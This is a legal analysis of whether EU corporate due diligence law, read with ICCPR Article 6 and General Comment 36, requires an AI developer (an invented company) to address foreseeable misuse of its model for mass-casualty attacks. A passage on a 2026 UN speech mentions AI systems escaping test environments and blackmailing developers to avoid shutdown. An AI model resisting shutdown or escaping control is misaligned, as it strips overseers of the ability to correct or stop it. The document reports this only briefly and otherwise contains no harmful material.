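# The Right to Life and Mass-Casualty AI Misuse in Corporate Due Diligence Law

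## The legal question and how the law is built

European Union law requires very large companies to look for harm that their business may do to human rights, and to take steps to prevent it. The right to life is first on the list of rights the law covers. If an AI developer can foresee that strangers may use its model to kill many people, is that a human rights impact that the law requires the developer to address?

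The harm at issue is mass-casualty misuse, in which an outsider deliberately uses an AI model to help kill or seriously injure many people, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on essential services. Criminal law deals with the attacker. The legal question about the developer is what it owes to strangers, before anyone has died, because someone else might misuse its model.

The law in question is the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (the Directive), published as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024). A directive requires the EU's member states to write its rules into their national law, which companies must then obey. In February 2026 the EU narrowed the Directive through Directive (EU) 2026/470 (the 2026 amendment), part of a package called Omnibus I. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due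 diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, the aim was to simplify companies' duties and so make the EU economy more competitive. The national rules will apply only from July 2029. No authority has yet enforced them against any company, so any answer to the legal question has to come from the Directive's text and the older human rights sources it draws on.

### What due diligence asks of a company

In ordinary business, due diligence means the checks that a buyer makes to protect itself before taking over another company, such as reviewing its debts, its lawsuits and the state of its buildings. Human rights due diligence instead examines the harm that a company might do to people. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) allow a company to include this work in its normal risk management, but only if it considers risks to the people who hold the rights as well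 as risks to itself.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company carrying out due diligence assesses the harm it causes or might cause, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its response is working, and reports on the result. A clothing company, for instance, would ask which of its factories might collapse or burn, pay to repair the worst of them, check the repairs, and publish what it did. The company should start this process as early as possible in a new activity and repeat it before major decisions, such as a product launch.

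The Directive turns this into a longer list of duties. A company must build due diligence into its policies, identify and assess harmful impacts, prevent or reduce those that might happen, end those that are happening, and remedy those that have happened. It must also consult the people affected, run a complaints procedure, monitor its own measures and report publicly.

These duties cover potential impacts as well as actual ones, so a company that never looked for a serious danger, such as mass-casualty misuse, can breach them even if nobody has died. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024), which are the numbered explanations before its articles, describe the main duties as "obligations of means". A company must take measures that can deal with the problem effectively and that fit its severity and likelihood. If it does so and someone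 still comes to harm, the harm alone does not put the company in breach.

### A treaty for states and a law for companies

The Directive takes the right to life from the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). The Covenant came into force in 1976, and 173 states had joined it by September 2021, according to *Human Rights Committee*, Northeastern University School of Law's online guide to the body that oversees the treaty. The first paragraph of Article 6 recognises that "every human being has the inherent right to life", requires the law to protect that right, and forbids arbitrary killing.

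Only states can join the Covenant, and its duties fall on them. The UN human rights office's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) explains that human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies. States can, and often must, pass laws that companies have to follow, such as a minimum working age. A company that employs small children breaks the national law on child labour, but not the treaty that led the state to pass it.

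The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, monitors how states carry out the Covenant. It examines states' reports and considers complaints from individuals and other states. It also publishes general comments, in which it explains in numbered paragraphs how it understands an article of the Covenant. A general comment doesn't settle a particular dispute, and states don't sign or ratify it. The Committee adopted *General comment No. 36*, on Article 6, at its session of October and November 2018 to replace two shorter comments from the 1980s. It is addressed to "States parties", the countries that have joined the Covenant, and covers, among many other things, their duty to protect people from killings by private actors. Because the comment is guidance for governments, a lawyer who wants to use it against a company has to connect the duties of states to those of the company.

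The UN's own attempt at such a route was the Guiding Principles. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, drew them up over six years, with 47 consultations and expert meetings. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of governments that is separate from the expert Committee, endorsed them in June 2011. The 31 principles fall into three groups. The first covers states' duty to protect people against abuse by companies. The second covers companies' responsibility to respect human rights, meaning they should not infringe them and should deal with any harm they are involved in. The third provides that victims should have access to a remedy.

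Ruggie deliberately chose the word "responsibility", which is weaker than "duty". The United Nations Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, and they separate a company's responsibility to respect human rights from its legal liability, which national law determines. A company that ignores them may break no law. But the United Nations human rights office called respect for human rights a minimum expectation of every company, and pointed out that a customer can write the same standard into a contract and enforce it in court. Investors, employees and the public may also hold it against a company that falls short.

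The Directive gives part of this standard the force of law. France, Germany and a few other countries had already passed due diligence laws, and the EU wanted common rules across its market. Once the national rules apply, supervisory authorities will be able to investigate and penalise companies that fall under them. Compensation for victims is less certain. The 2026 amendment removed the requirement that every member state let victims sue under a common set of rules, although Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urged member states to provide for such claims anyway. It is also unsettled how companies should carry out their duties in practice. Human Rights Watch sent the European Commission a submission in July 2026 and then called for robust guidelines in *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026).

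Unlike the Guiding Principles, the Directive is legally binding, but it is narrower. The Guiding Principles apply to companies of every size and to all internationally recognised human rights. The Directive applies only to very large companies and covers only harm that meets a fixed definition.

### The definition of an adverse human rights impact

The Directive requires companies to look for "adverse human rights impacts". If mass-casualty misuse falls outside that term, an AI developer has no human rights duty under the Directive to look for it, however many people might die.

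The European Union defines an "adverse human rights impact" in Article 3(1)(c) as "an impact on persons resulting from" the abuse of a human right. A right can qualify in two ways, which lawyers call the limbs of the definition.

The first limb relies on a list of 16 entries in Part I, Section 1 of the Directive's Annex. They range from the right to life and the ban on torture, through privacy, child labour and trade union rights, to some kinds of environmental damage and the unlawful taking of land. A company's abuse of one of these rights is an adverse human rights impact if it affects people. The rights have the same meaning as in the treaties listed in Section 2 of the Annex, the first of which is the Covenant.

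The second limb is for rights that those treaties protect but the list omits. Freedom of expression is an example: it is in the Covenant but has no entry of its own. An abuse of an unlisted right counts only on three conditions:

- a company or other legal entity is able to abuse the right;
- the abuse directly impairs a legal interest that the listed treaties protect;
- the company "could have reasonably foreseen the risk" to the right, given the circumstances of the case. These include the nature and extent of its business and its chain of activities (its suppliers and a limited set of distributors), its economic sector, and the place and setting in which it operates.

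The legislators explained in the recitals that they wanted to cover human rights comprehensively, and the second limb covers what the list omits. The conditions keep it from covering too much. For example, the Covenant also contains the right to a fair trial, and those who can deny someone a fair trial are mostly courts and governments. Without the first condition, companies would have to search for abuses that they could hardly commit.

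The right to life is the first entry on the list, so a complaint about mass-casualty misuse can rest on the first limb alone, without satisfying the three conditions. The complainant then has less to prove under the definition, though perhaps not in the case as a whole. The first limb still requires an "abuse", which may raise the question of what a company can do to a right. Foreseeability may also still matter, either through the law on Article 6 or through the duty to identify potential impacts.

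The right-to-life entry has two sentences. The first names the right and requires that it be interpreted "in line with Article 6(1)" of the Covenant, so a law about companies relies on a treaty written for states. The second gives one example of abuse, in which security guards protecting the company's resources, facilities or personnel cause a person's death "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company". The guards may be private or public, so they could be police officers or soldiers who are not on the company's payroll.

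Anyone trying to apply the entry to AI will start from that example, which supports arguments on both sides. In both situations, someone other than the company does the killing, and the company is accused of failing to prevent it. But guards work for the company's benefit at places it has chosen, and the company can train them or ask for replacements, whereas a person who uses an AI model to plan a massacre is a stranger acting for their own purposes.

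The entry says that abuse of the right to life "includes, but is not restricted to" deaths of this kind, which leaves room for other cases without defining them. The Annex has no entry on artificial intelligence. Entry 15, on environmental damage that among other things cuts people off from safe drinking water, also refers to Article 6(1), so within the Annex the article covers more than deaths caused by guards. How much more is open to argument.

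The 2026 amendment changed the size thresholds and several duties but left the 2024 wording of the definition and the right-to-life entry unchanged.

### Developer D

An invented company, Developer D, makes it possible to test these rules on one set of facts.

D is a US company with a net turnover of EUR 2 billion in the EU in each of two consecutive years. It develops a general-purpose AI model, which can help with tasks ranging from writing software to explaining biology. Some customers buy access directly from D, and others get it through a cloud company that offers the same model to its own customers.

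D's own tests show that the model gives people without scientific training meaningful help with tasks involved in making biological weapons. D has safeguards meant to prevent this, but the tests show that they sometimes fail.

The date is after July 2029, so the national rules under the Directive apply. A user unknown to D then uses the model to plan an attack.

This case might be easier than a real one because D's own files show what it knew or suspected. It is also harder in some ways, because the attacker is not D's employee, supplier or distributor, and D may not know which of its many users to worry about. The sale through the cloud company also puts a second business between D and some of the people who use its model.

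### The questions in order

A lawyer advising D, or a regulator deciding whether to investigate it, would have to work through these questions:

1. What does the right to life in Article 6 of the Covenant require when the threat comes from a private person, and how much weight does General Comment 36 carry?
2. Can a company "abuse" the right to life by making it easier for a stranger to kill?
3. What does the law mean by a reasonably foreseeable risk, and how specific must the warning signs be?
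4. Does the evidence about AI models, including D's own tests, show that mass-casualty misuse is foreseeable in that sense?
5. Does the Directive cover D at all, and does it cover the activity in question, either as part of D's own operations, such as training, testing and releasing the model, or as part of its chain of activities?
6. If it does, how high must D rank this risk among the others it has found, and which preventive measures must it take?
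7. If D does too little, who can complain or sue, and before which authority or court?

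## Reading Article 6 and General Comment 36

The sentence of Article 6(1) most relevant to mass-casualty misuse is "This right shall be protected by law." A separate sentence bans arbitrary killing, which covers a government that kills its critics. When a private individual kills with the help of an AI model, no official has killed anyone, so the complaint against the state has to be that it did too little to stop the killer. The Directive refers to Article 6(1) as a whole, which includes the duty to protect the right to life by law.

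In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee explained what it thinks Article 6 requires. Of the comment's 70 paragraphs, 20 concern the death penalty, and many others deal with abortion, policing or prisons. About ten bear on AI misuse. All of these are about the duties of states, but the Committee wrote that states "must" do some things and only that they "should" do others, a difference a lawyer would pay attention to.

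### Killings by private persons

In paragraph 6, the Committee defines deprivation of life as harm that ends a life, is either intentional or "otherwise foreseeable and preventable", and is caused by an act or a failure to act. A state can therefore be responsible for a death that it did not intend and contributed to only by failing to act, if it could have foreseen and prevented the death.

In October 2017, some Committee members found this definition speculative and expected it to cause problems of interpretation, while others thought practising lawyers would find it useful, according to the UN Geneva meeting summary *Human Rights Committee Resumes Discussion on Draft General Comment* (2017). The Committee adopted the paragraph a few days later, after replacing "deliberate" with "intentional" (UN Geneva, 2017). A complainant in an AI case would rely on the other half of the definition,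 foreseeable and preventable harm, since nobody suggests that a developer like D wants its users to kill.

Paragraph 7 sets out the duties that follow from this definition. States must not kill arbitrarily, and they must also "exercise due diligence" to protect people from being killed by others whose conduct is not attributable to the state. The duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations", and a state can breach it even if nobody dies.

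That last point helps anyone who wants to hold a state to account before an attack, but the precedent the Committee cites for it is narrow. In *Chongwe v. Zambia*, police shot and wounded an opposition politician, who survived. The state's own agents attacked a particular man, which is very different from a government failing to regulate a risky product that nobody has yet misused.

Paragraph 20 requires states to make murder and terrorism crimes, but their duty goes further. In paragraph 18 the Committee reads the words "protected by law" in Article 6(1) as an obligation to adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from "private persons and entities". This reading matters for the Directive because the right-to-life entry in its Annex refers only to Article 6(1). In paragraph 21 the Committee also relies on Article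 2(1), the Covenant's general duty to ensure people's rights. If it had relied on Article 2(1) alone, a company could have argued that the entry excludes the duty to protect. A company can still argue that only a state can protect anything "by law".

Paragraph 21 limits the duty to "reasonable, positive measures" that do not put disproportionate burdens on states, so they do not have to prevent every murder. States must take "adequate preventive measures" against "reasonably foreseen threats" of killing by criminals, organised crime and armed or terrorist groups. The same paragraph elsewhere uses "foreseeable". The difference may be accidental, but "foreseen" suggests that the state must actually have known of the threat. In D's case, D is the one who knows, and the government may never see D's test results unless a law requires D to report them. A complainant could argue that the state failed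 in its duty by not having such a law.

The Committee adds that states should "reduce the proliferation of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorized individuals". It expects governments to make the means of killing harder to get before knowing who will use them. Although an AI model is not a weapon in any ordinary sense, this expectation is useful in a case like D's, where nobody could have named the attacker in advance.

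States must also take measures, "including continuous supervision", to prevent private entities from arbitrarily depriving people of life. So the Committee thinks a company can deprive someone of life. Its examples are transport companies, hospitals and security firms, which all deal directly with their possible victims. But D has never had any contact with the people its user plans to kill.

Paragraph 15 also applies to security firms. It requires states that authorise private bodies to use lethal force to ensure that those bodies are adequately trained, and that they are monitored and controlled. This is close to the Directive's own example of badly supervised guards. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) shows that the Committee added the reference to training in April 2018 at Amnesty International's suggestion. Six months later, Yuval Shany, the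 rapporteur for the draft, had "or abuses" added where the paragraph referred to people involved in human rights "violations". He explained that the UN uses "human rights abuses" when it refers to private actors, according to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018). The Directive's definition also uses the word "abuse".

If a government did learn of D's test results, it would have to respond under paragraphs 18 and 21, because it could foresee a threat to life from private persons. It would have some choice about how to respond and could take the cost into account. It could require developers to test their models and repair safeguards that fail, or restrict who may use the most dangerous functions. Article 6 would probably not oblige it to ban the model.

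### Victims abroad, disasters and future generations

D is a US company that sells in the EU, and the victims of an attack could live anywhere. Under paragraph 22, states must protect people against deprivation of life by "foreign corporations operating within their territory", which is D's position in Europe. They must also ensure that activities on their territory are consistent with Article 6 if those activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere. The Committee expressly includes companies' activities and wants governments to take account of international standards of corporate responsibility, such as the UN Guiding Principles.

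The UN Human Rights Committee did not define "direct", and both sides could make a reasonable argument about its meaning. D's lawyers would argue that releasing a model affects nobody's life until a user decides to kill, and that the user's decision makes the impact indirect. A complainant would reply that paragraph 21 is all about deaths in which a private killer makes the final decision, so such a decision cannot by itself put a death outside Article 6. The Committee had considered a stricter test. Its minutes from 2017 show that a draft referred to a "direct, significant and foreseeable" effect. The final version drops "significant" and qualifies "foreseeable" with "reasonably".

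The United States does not accept that its duties reach this far. Article 2(1) of the Covenant obliges a state to ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and US governments have long held that a person must meet both conditions. The US government referred again to this position in a 2017 submission to the Committee, and bases it on the "ordinary meaning" of the article. On this view, the United States has no duty under the Covenant to someone whom D's user kills in Spain. The disagreement matters less in a case under the Directive, because D's duty would come from the national law of an EU member state and would not depend on how the United States reads the Covenant.

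Paragraph 26 concerns general conditions in society that threaten life, from gun violence and traffic accidents to hunger. Among other things, states should draw up contingency plans, when necessary, for disasters such as hurricanes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". An earlier draft had only "cyber-attacks" in place of the quoted phrase.

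The Committee accepts that a cyberattack can endanger the right to life, and the kind of attack it describes counts as mass-casualty misuse. But it lists the attack alongside tsunamis, as a disaster that states should prepare for. A good preparedness plan keeps hospitals running when the power fails, but it doesn't stop the attacker from getting help. A complainant who wants prevention has to rely on paragraphs 18 and 21.

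Paragraph 62 concerns environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, and calls for measures such as environmental standards and impact assessments. Two of its ideas would also suit an argument about AI and an engineered pandemic that could end humanity. The Committee writes of the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, and it tells states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", which means roughly that they should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger.

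Future generations have a weak position even in environmental law. ASIL Insights (2025) explains that the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, did not give them a firm legal position and treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpretation. In D's case a complainant does not need the paragraph, because the people in danger are already alive.

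### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only AI systems that the Committee mentions in General Comment 36. In paragraph 65, it says that states must always consider the effect on the right to life when they deploy, use, sell or buy weapons, or study, develop, acquire or adopt them. It gives the example of autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who bears legal responsibility for their use. In the Committee's view, states should not develop such systems and put them into operation without first establishing that their use "conforms with article 6" and with other relevant international law.

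This sentence would appeal to a critic of D because replacing "weapon systems" with "AI models" turns it into a rule that nobody may release a model before showing that it is compatible with the right to life. D could hardly show that, since its own tests show that its safeguards sometimes fail.

The text does not allow the substitution. It applies to states that deal in weapons, and to weapons and means or methods of warfare, not to civilians who misuse a civilian product. D is not a state, and its general-purpose model is not a weapon. The Committee's concern about a machine that kills without human feeling or judgement does not fit either, because in mass-casualty misuse a human being decides to kill and the machine gives technical help.

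The minutes also show how unsure the members were. On 3 April 2018 they spent an hour on the paragraph. Some states had objected that new weapons were a matter for international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and some had asked the Committee to delete the sentence on when autonomous weapons may be used. One member, de Frouville, warned his colleagues that they had no experience of the subject. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was reluctant to keep the sentence. Shany did not believe that autonomous weapons were inherently less compatible with the right to life than human-operated ones, because machines also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead people to commit war crimes.

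The Committee members also debated the word "should". Cleveland, another member, wanted the text to say that states "must not" put such systems into operation. Shany replied that using "must" would require the Committee to remove its reference to development, and the Committee kept both "should" and the reference. The version Shany read out at the end of the meeting said that these systems should not be "developed or put into operation". The published text says "developed and put into operation", which leaves it open to argument whether a state may build such a weapon and store it.

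Some remarks at that meeting came closer to the problem of misuse than anything in the final text. Fathalla wanted to keep the reference to development partly because so many illegally traded weapons reach non-state actors. When the members later discussed whether to mention the sale of weapons, Shany pointed out that a seller no longer controls what happens to a weapon, and Cleveland argued that states selling weapons should consider what buyers might do with them. The Committee added sale to the paragraph. D has a similar problem when it offers its model through a cloud company, but it has a better chance of addressing it than an arms dealer does, because it can write conditions into the contract and withdraw access later. The members, however, were talking about governments that sell arms.

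The scope of paragraph 65 widened during drafting. In 2016 the draft still described lethal robots "for use in military operations" (UN Geneva, 2016), but the final text omits that phrase, so it would also apply to an armed police robot. Heyns, who supported a firm statement, thought the comment had to remain relevant for 10 or 20 years. A complainant can fairly cite the paragraph as evidence that the Committee will apply Article 6 while a technology is still in development, and will expect whoever wants to use it to prove that it is safe. The paragraph is a helpful analogy, but a court could decline to follow it without contradicting anything the Committee wrote.

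### Weapons of mass destruction

Paragraph 66 is a better basis for the argument, although it does not mention AI. In it, the Committee writes that states "must take all necessary measures" against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and must also keep these weapons from "non-State actors".

A user who asks D's model for help with a biological weapon is a non-state actor trying to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. The duty to prevent this covers every route to the weapon, including a model that is not itself a weapon. A state might have to act at a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens, at a firm that sells equipment, or at a developer whose model supplies the knowledge that an amateur lacks. The wording is also stronger than in the other paragraphs. The Committee wrote "must" where paragraph 65 has "should not", and it asked for "all necessary measures" without paragraph 21's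 limit on disproportionate burdens.

The draft already included non-state actors by July 2016, UN Geneva reported. When the Committee returned to the paragraph in April 2018, its members broadened it by endorsing a proposal to mention acquiring, transferring and selling such weapons, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018). Some members asked for stronger language.

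The term "weapons of mass destruction" usually includes biological and chemical weapons, and the Committee's words "in particular" present nuclear weapons as one example of that class. D's lawyers would say that the paragraph is really about nuclear weapons, and they would have some support. Nuclear weapons are the example the Committee chose to name, it had dealt with them in its 1984 comment, and in April 2018 several members wanted above all to encourage nuclear disarmament. Roger Clark, a Rutgers law professor, described international law in his 2018 talk *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons* as developing "by accretion and cross-fertilization from discrete areas". Applying a rule from arms control to AI models that teach biology would be a fairly modest example of this.

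A government defending itself could argue that Article 6 adds nothing to the treaties it has already joined, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, because the Committee ends the sentence with the words "all in accordance with their international obligations". The position of the paragraph gives this reading some support. In October 2018 Shany moved both weapons paragraphs to the part of the comment on how Article 6 relates to other articles and other bodies of law, because he thought they would fit better there. The opposite reading is that the Committee wanted states to treat their arms control duties as duties to protect life, so that a state which neglects them also breaches the Covenant. This reading seems more natural, since otherwise there would have been little reason to put the paragraph in a comment on the right to life.

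The paragraph does not help with cyberattacks, which people do not usually count as weapons of mass destruction even when they cut off essential services. A complainant in a cyberattack case has only the general duty in paragraphs 18 and 21, with its limit on burdens, and the planning advice in paragraph 26. An argument from General Comment 36 is therefore much stronger if D's user plans to spread a disease than if the user plans to shut down a water system, though both could kill many people.

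For the biological case, the paragraphs are best read together. Paragraph 66 sets out what states must prevent, and paragraphs 18 and 21 direct them to use laws and other measures against private persons to prevent it. If a government knew that models like D's were helping amateurs towards biological weapons and left developers free to ignore the problem, it would find it hard to claim that it had taken all necessary measures.

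### How much authority the comment has

The members of the Committee adopted General Comment 36 by consensus on 30 October 2018, without a vote by states. Drafting had begun more than three years earlier with a half-day of general discussion (UN Geneva, 2018). How much weight should a court or regulator give the text?

The answer lawyers quote most often comes from the International Court of Justice. *Diallo* (2010) concerned the Democratic Republic of the Congo's detention and expulsion of a Guinean businessman. The Court said that it was not obliged to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it "great weight", because states had set up this independent body specifically to supervise the treaty. It had in mind the Committee's general comments as well as its decisions on individual complaints.

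Some governments give the comment much less weight. In their comments on the draft of General Comment 36, Australia, Japan and the United States challenged the Committee's mandate, according to UN Geneva. States told the Committee that the comment would not bind them and that the Committee's output consisted of guidelines and opinions. Shany listed other criticisms for his colleagues, including sweeping language, wording that sounded mandatory, a habit of drawing general rules from individual cases, and an attempt to read too many other rights into Article 6.

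Some members called this hazardous because other states might start to do the same. They argued that states had accepted the Committee as the primary interpreter of the Covenant. They conceded that the comment was not legally binding and called it a useful guide. Shany described general comments as authoritative interpretations of binding obligations. The two descriptions are compatible because the Covenant binds states, and the comment is strong but rebuttable evidence of what the Covenant means.

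The most detailed objections in the UN Human Rights Committee minutes concern the last two paragraphs, on war and peace. Canada wanted the Committee to delete both. The United Kingdom thought one of them aspirational and the other beyond the Committee's mandate. France found the paragraph on aggression too broad because it left out self-defence. The United States argued that the Committee was exceeding its mandate by taking up a subject that belonged to the UN Security Council. The Committee kept both paragraphs, with changes.

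Committee members disagreed about how far they could go beyond existing law. In April 2018, Iwasawa told them to keep to what the law was rather than what it should be, and not to introduce new obligations for states. Ben Achour complained that the Committee sometimes claimed the right to set new rules and sometimes refused to act like a legislature. On the day of adoption, Pazartzis praised the text as "a careful balance of codification and progressive development", according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3561st meeting* (2018). A government that dislikes a paragraph can cite that phrase and ask whether the paragraph codifies existing law or develops it.

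The paragraphs of General Comment 36 differ in how much legal support they have. The duty to protect people from private killers is well established. The Committee supports it with its own earlier general comment on states' obligations and with case law from the European Court of Human Rights, and courts have applied versions of it for decades. Paragraph 66 builds on an earlier comment and on treaties that most states have joined, although applying it to AI models would be new. Paragraph 65 has the weakest support, because the Committee members who wrote it had no cases to draw on, and they knew this. A lawyer acting against D would do well to begin with paragraphs 18 and 21, add 66 for biological weapons, and cite 65 only as an illustration. Whether EU courts would follow the Committee when interpreting the Directive is a separate question.

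### Article 6 and AI at the United Nations

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has spoken more directly about the dangers of AI than any other UN official, though he is not a member of the Committee. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for human rights impact assessments while companies design, develop and deploy AI, and told UN News (2026) that technology companies must follow the UN's principles on business and human rights.

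Volker Türk (2026) went much further in *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. He said he shared the fear of "industry insiders" that advanced AI might become an "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and for companies to work together much more closely on security. He said he would write to AI companies within days to urge them to reduce the risks they control.

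The speech does very little to apply Article 6. Türk did not cite the article or General Comment 36 in the passage on AI. The dangers he described were an AI that escapes from its test environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. In both, the system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. He did not mention the danger D has to worry about, which is a person using an obedient model to commit mass murder.

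Elsewhere in the speech, the High Commissioner responded to reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and joined calls for an urgent prohibition of weapons that can kill without human involvement. Autonomous weapons are the only kind of AI that both he and the Committee have addressed. The Committee did not go as far in 2018, when it allowed for autonomous weapons that comply with Article 6.

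Neither Türk nor the Council can turn these demands into law, since the Council cannot bind states, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) pointed out. The same article reported that Türk named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the UN's transcript of the speech doesn't mention any company by name. His promised letters could still have some legal use, because a developer that received one would find it harder to say later that nobody had warned it about the risks of its models. Its lawyers would probably reply that a warning about AI escaping human control did not alert the developer to customers who want to make biological weapons.

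## Deciding whether a company can abuse the right to life by enabling misuse

General Comment 36 gives governments a duty to protect people from private killers, and the duty is fairly strong where the killer wants a biological weapon. But Developer D is not a government, and the Directive requires it to look for mass-casualty misuse only if the deaths would result from an abuse of the right to life. The attacker plainly abuses that right. The hardest part of the case against D is probably showing that it also abuses the right by supplying a model that helps the attacker.

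### Why the Covenant does not bind companies directly

Paragraph 8 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004), on states' obligations under the Covenant, states that these obligations bind states and "do not, as such, have direct horizontal effect" in international law, meaning that they don't apply directly between private parties. The family of someone who dies in an attack planned with D's model therefore can't make the simplest argument against D, that it breached Article 6, because D owed them nothing under that article.

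But in the same paragraph, the Committee explained that a state fully meets its obligations only if it also protects people against private acts that would impair their rights, as far as those rights can apply between private parties. The right to life can apply between private parties because they are able to kill people.

UN treaty bodies have largely kept to this approach, which holds the state responsible for what private parties do. According to GroJIL's *The Horizontal Effect of International Human Rights Law* (2018), when a private company carried out a public function, such as running a prison, these bodies focused on attributing its conduct to the state and on the state's duty to regulate it. Attributing conduct to the state in this way would not help against D, which performs no public function.

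However, states are free to create a horizontal duty in their own law, and the Committee let them choose how to put the Covenant into effect. A sister body, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, noted in its *General Comment No 24* that people in some countries can already take businesses to court over economic and social rights. They can ask courts to impose duties to adopt certain measures as well as duties to refrain from harmful conduct.

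The Directive leads to laws of this kind, in which Article 6(1) only defines the right. This answers the objection that the Covenant does not bind companies. A harder objection is that a government must protect people against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons, and nobody thinks a supermarket chain has to do the same. A court would therefore have to decide how much of Article 6 can apply to a company.

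### The broad reading

A complainant would start with the wording of the right-to-life entry. Since abuse "includes, but is not restricted to" deaths caused by badly supervised guards, the legislators must have had other abuses in mind, which they left for authorities and courts to work out. They also listed a right, whereas the next entry in the Annex is "the prohibition of torture". If they had wanted to cover only killing by companies and their guards, they could have listed a prohibition of killing.

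The entry must also be interpreted in line with Article 6(1), and paragraph 3 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 warns against reading the right to life narrowly. It says the right protects people from acts and failures to act that are meant to cause, or "may be expected to cause", an early or unnatural death. This is more useful against a company than the paragraphs on states' duties, because it describes what the right protects people from without specifying who poses the threat. The definition of deprivation of life in paragraph 6, which can include foreseeable and preventable harm caused by a failure to act, doesn't specify the wrongdoer either. A complainant who relies on these two paragraphs is making a claim about what it means to deprive someone of life and whether D's conduct fits that description, rather than asking D to take on a government's duties.

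The last step relies on the entry's own example, in which the company has killed nobody and may have been horrified by the death. Its fault lies in "a lack of instruction or control". D also controls something that can contribute to a death. D decides which requests the model should refuse, and can monitor how customers use the service and cut them off. D's own tests have shown that this control sometimes fails.

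Other provisions of *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) suggest that the legislators were thinking about products as well as factories and mines. A company may have to consult stakeholders, including people whose rights its "products, services and operations" could directly affect, and the 2026 amendment kept those words. Risk factors include facts about products and services. A company may also have to change its "design and distribution practices" as a preventive measure. These provisions don't settle what counts as an abuse, but it would be odd for the law to make a company reconsider the design of a product if harm from the product could never matter.

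A complainant could also argue, more simply, that the attacker's murders are the abuse, because the first limb of the definition, which covers the listed rights, refers to "an abuse" without specifying whose. The only question about D would then be whether the impact is one "arising from" its own operations, the phrase Article 8 uses for what a company must identify. The guards example can also support this reading, because grammatically the guards cause the death.

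This spares the complainant from proving that D abused anything. But the claim then depends entirely on what "arising from" means, and a murder with a kitchen knife also arises, in some sense, from the operations of the company that made the knife. Anyone defending the broad reading must distinguish D from the knife maker. The obvious criteria are how much the product helps the killer, what the company knew, and how much control it kept after the sale.

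### The narrow reading

D's lawyers would also use the example of the guards. Courts often assume that the unnamed items in a law's open list resemble the named ones, and guards act on the company's behalf. The entry on torture gives the same example, and none of the 16 entries mentions harm that a customer does with a product. On this view, "not restricted to" can cover a company's drivers, its private police or perhaps a contractor who ignores fire safety, but not a stranger who buys access to a chatbot.

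They would add that "abuse" suggests a wrong that the company itself commits. The legislators evidently pictured companies as the abusers, because for rights outside the list they required that "the human right can be abused by a company or legal entity". It would be strange if the listed rights worked differently and a company had to answer for anyone's abuse of them.

Supporters of the narrow reading can also answer the Committee's references to omissions. Failing to prevent someone else's crime is mostly a breach of the duty to protect, which the Guiding Principles assign to states, not companies. If Article 6(1) brought that whole duty into the Directive, a company would have to protect people from crime as the police do, but without police powers.

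Finally, D's conduct leads to deaths only through a stranger's crime. Courts in many countries hesitate to hold someone responsible for harm that another adult freely chose to cause. They make exceptions, especially where the purpose of the duty was to prevent that kind of crime, as with a warehouse owner's duty to lock up explosives. D's duty might be like this, but the complainant has to prove it.

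This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a guard who shoots a protester without justification also chooses to commit a crime, and the entry still counts the death as an abuse if the company's lack of control led to it. It is harder to dismiss the argument that a company's relationship with its guards differs from its relationship with its users. A company that hires armed guards has decided to put those particular people in a position to kill, whereas D would have turned its user away if it had known the plan.

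### What the legislators meant by "abuse"

The recitals of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024) address this point in only one sentence. Under recital 32, "abuse" should be interpreted in line with international human rights law. This can support either answer, because that law recognises harm by private actors and through omissions but generally places the legal duties on states.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal defined an adverse human rights impact in terms of a "violation" of a right. Before the final negotiations, six organisations warned in Amnesty International's *Recommendations for material scope (human rights)* that this word risked raising the threshold, so that companies might address fewer impacts and victims might find it harder to prove in court that a company's due diligence had been insufficient. They preferred the European Parliament's definition, which covered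 any action that "removes or reduces" people's ability to enjoy a right. The Directive uses "abuse", the word the governments in the Council had chosen.

D's lawyers would argue that an effect on the right to life can't be enough by itself, because the legislators had Parliament's effects-based wording before them and did not adopt it. Under that wording, D would have a harder case, since a model that helps a killer certainly reduces other people's ability to enjoy the right to life. The complainant's best answer is that the legislators did not keep "violation" either.

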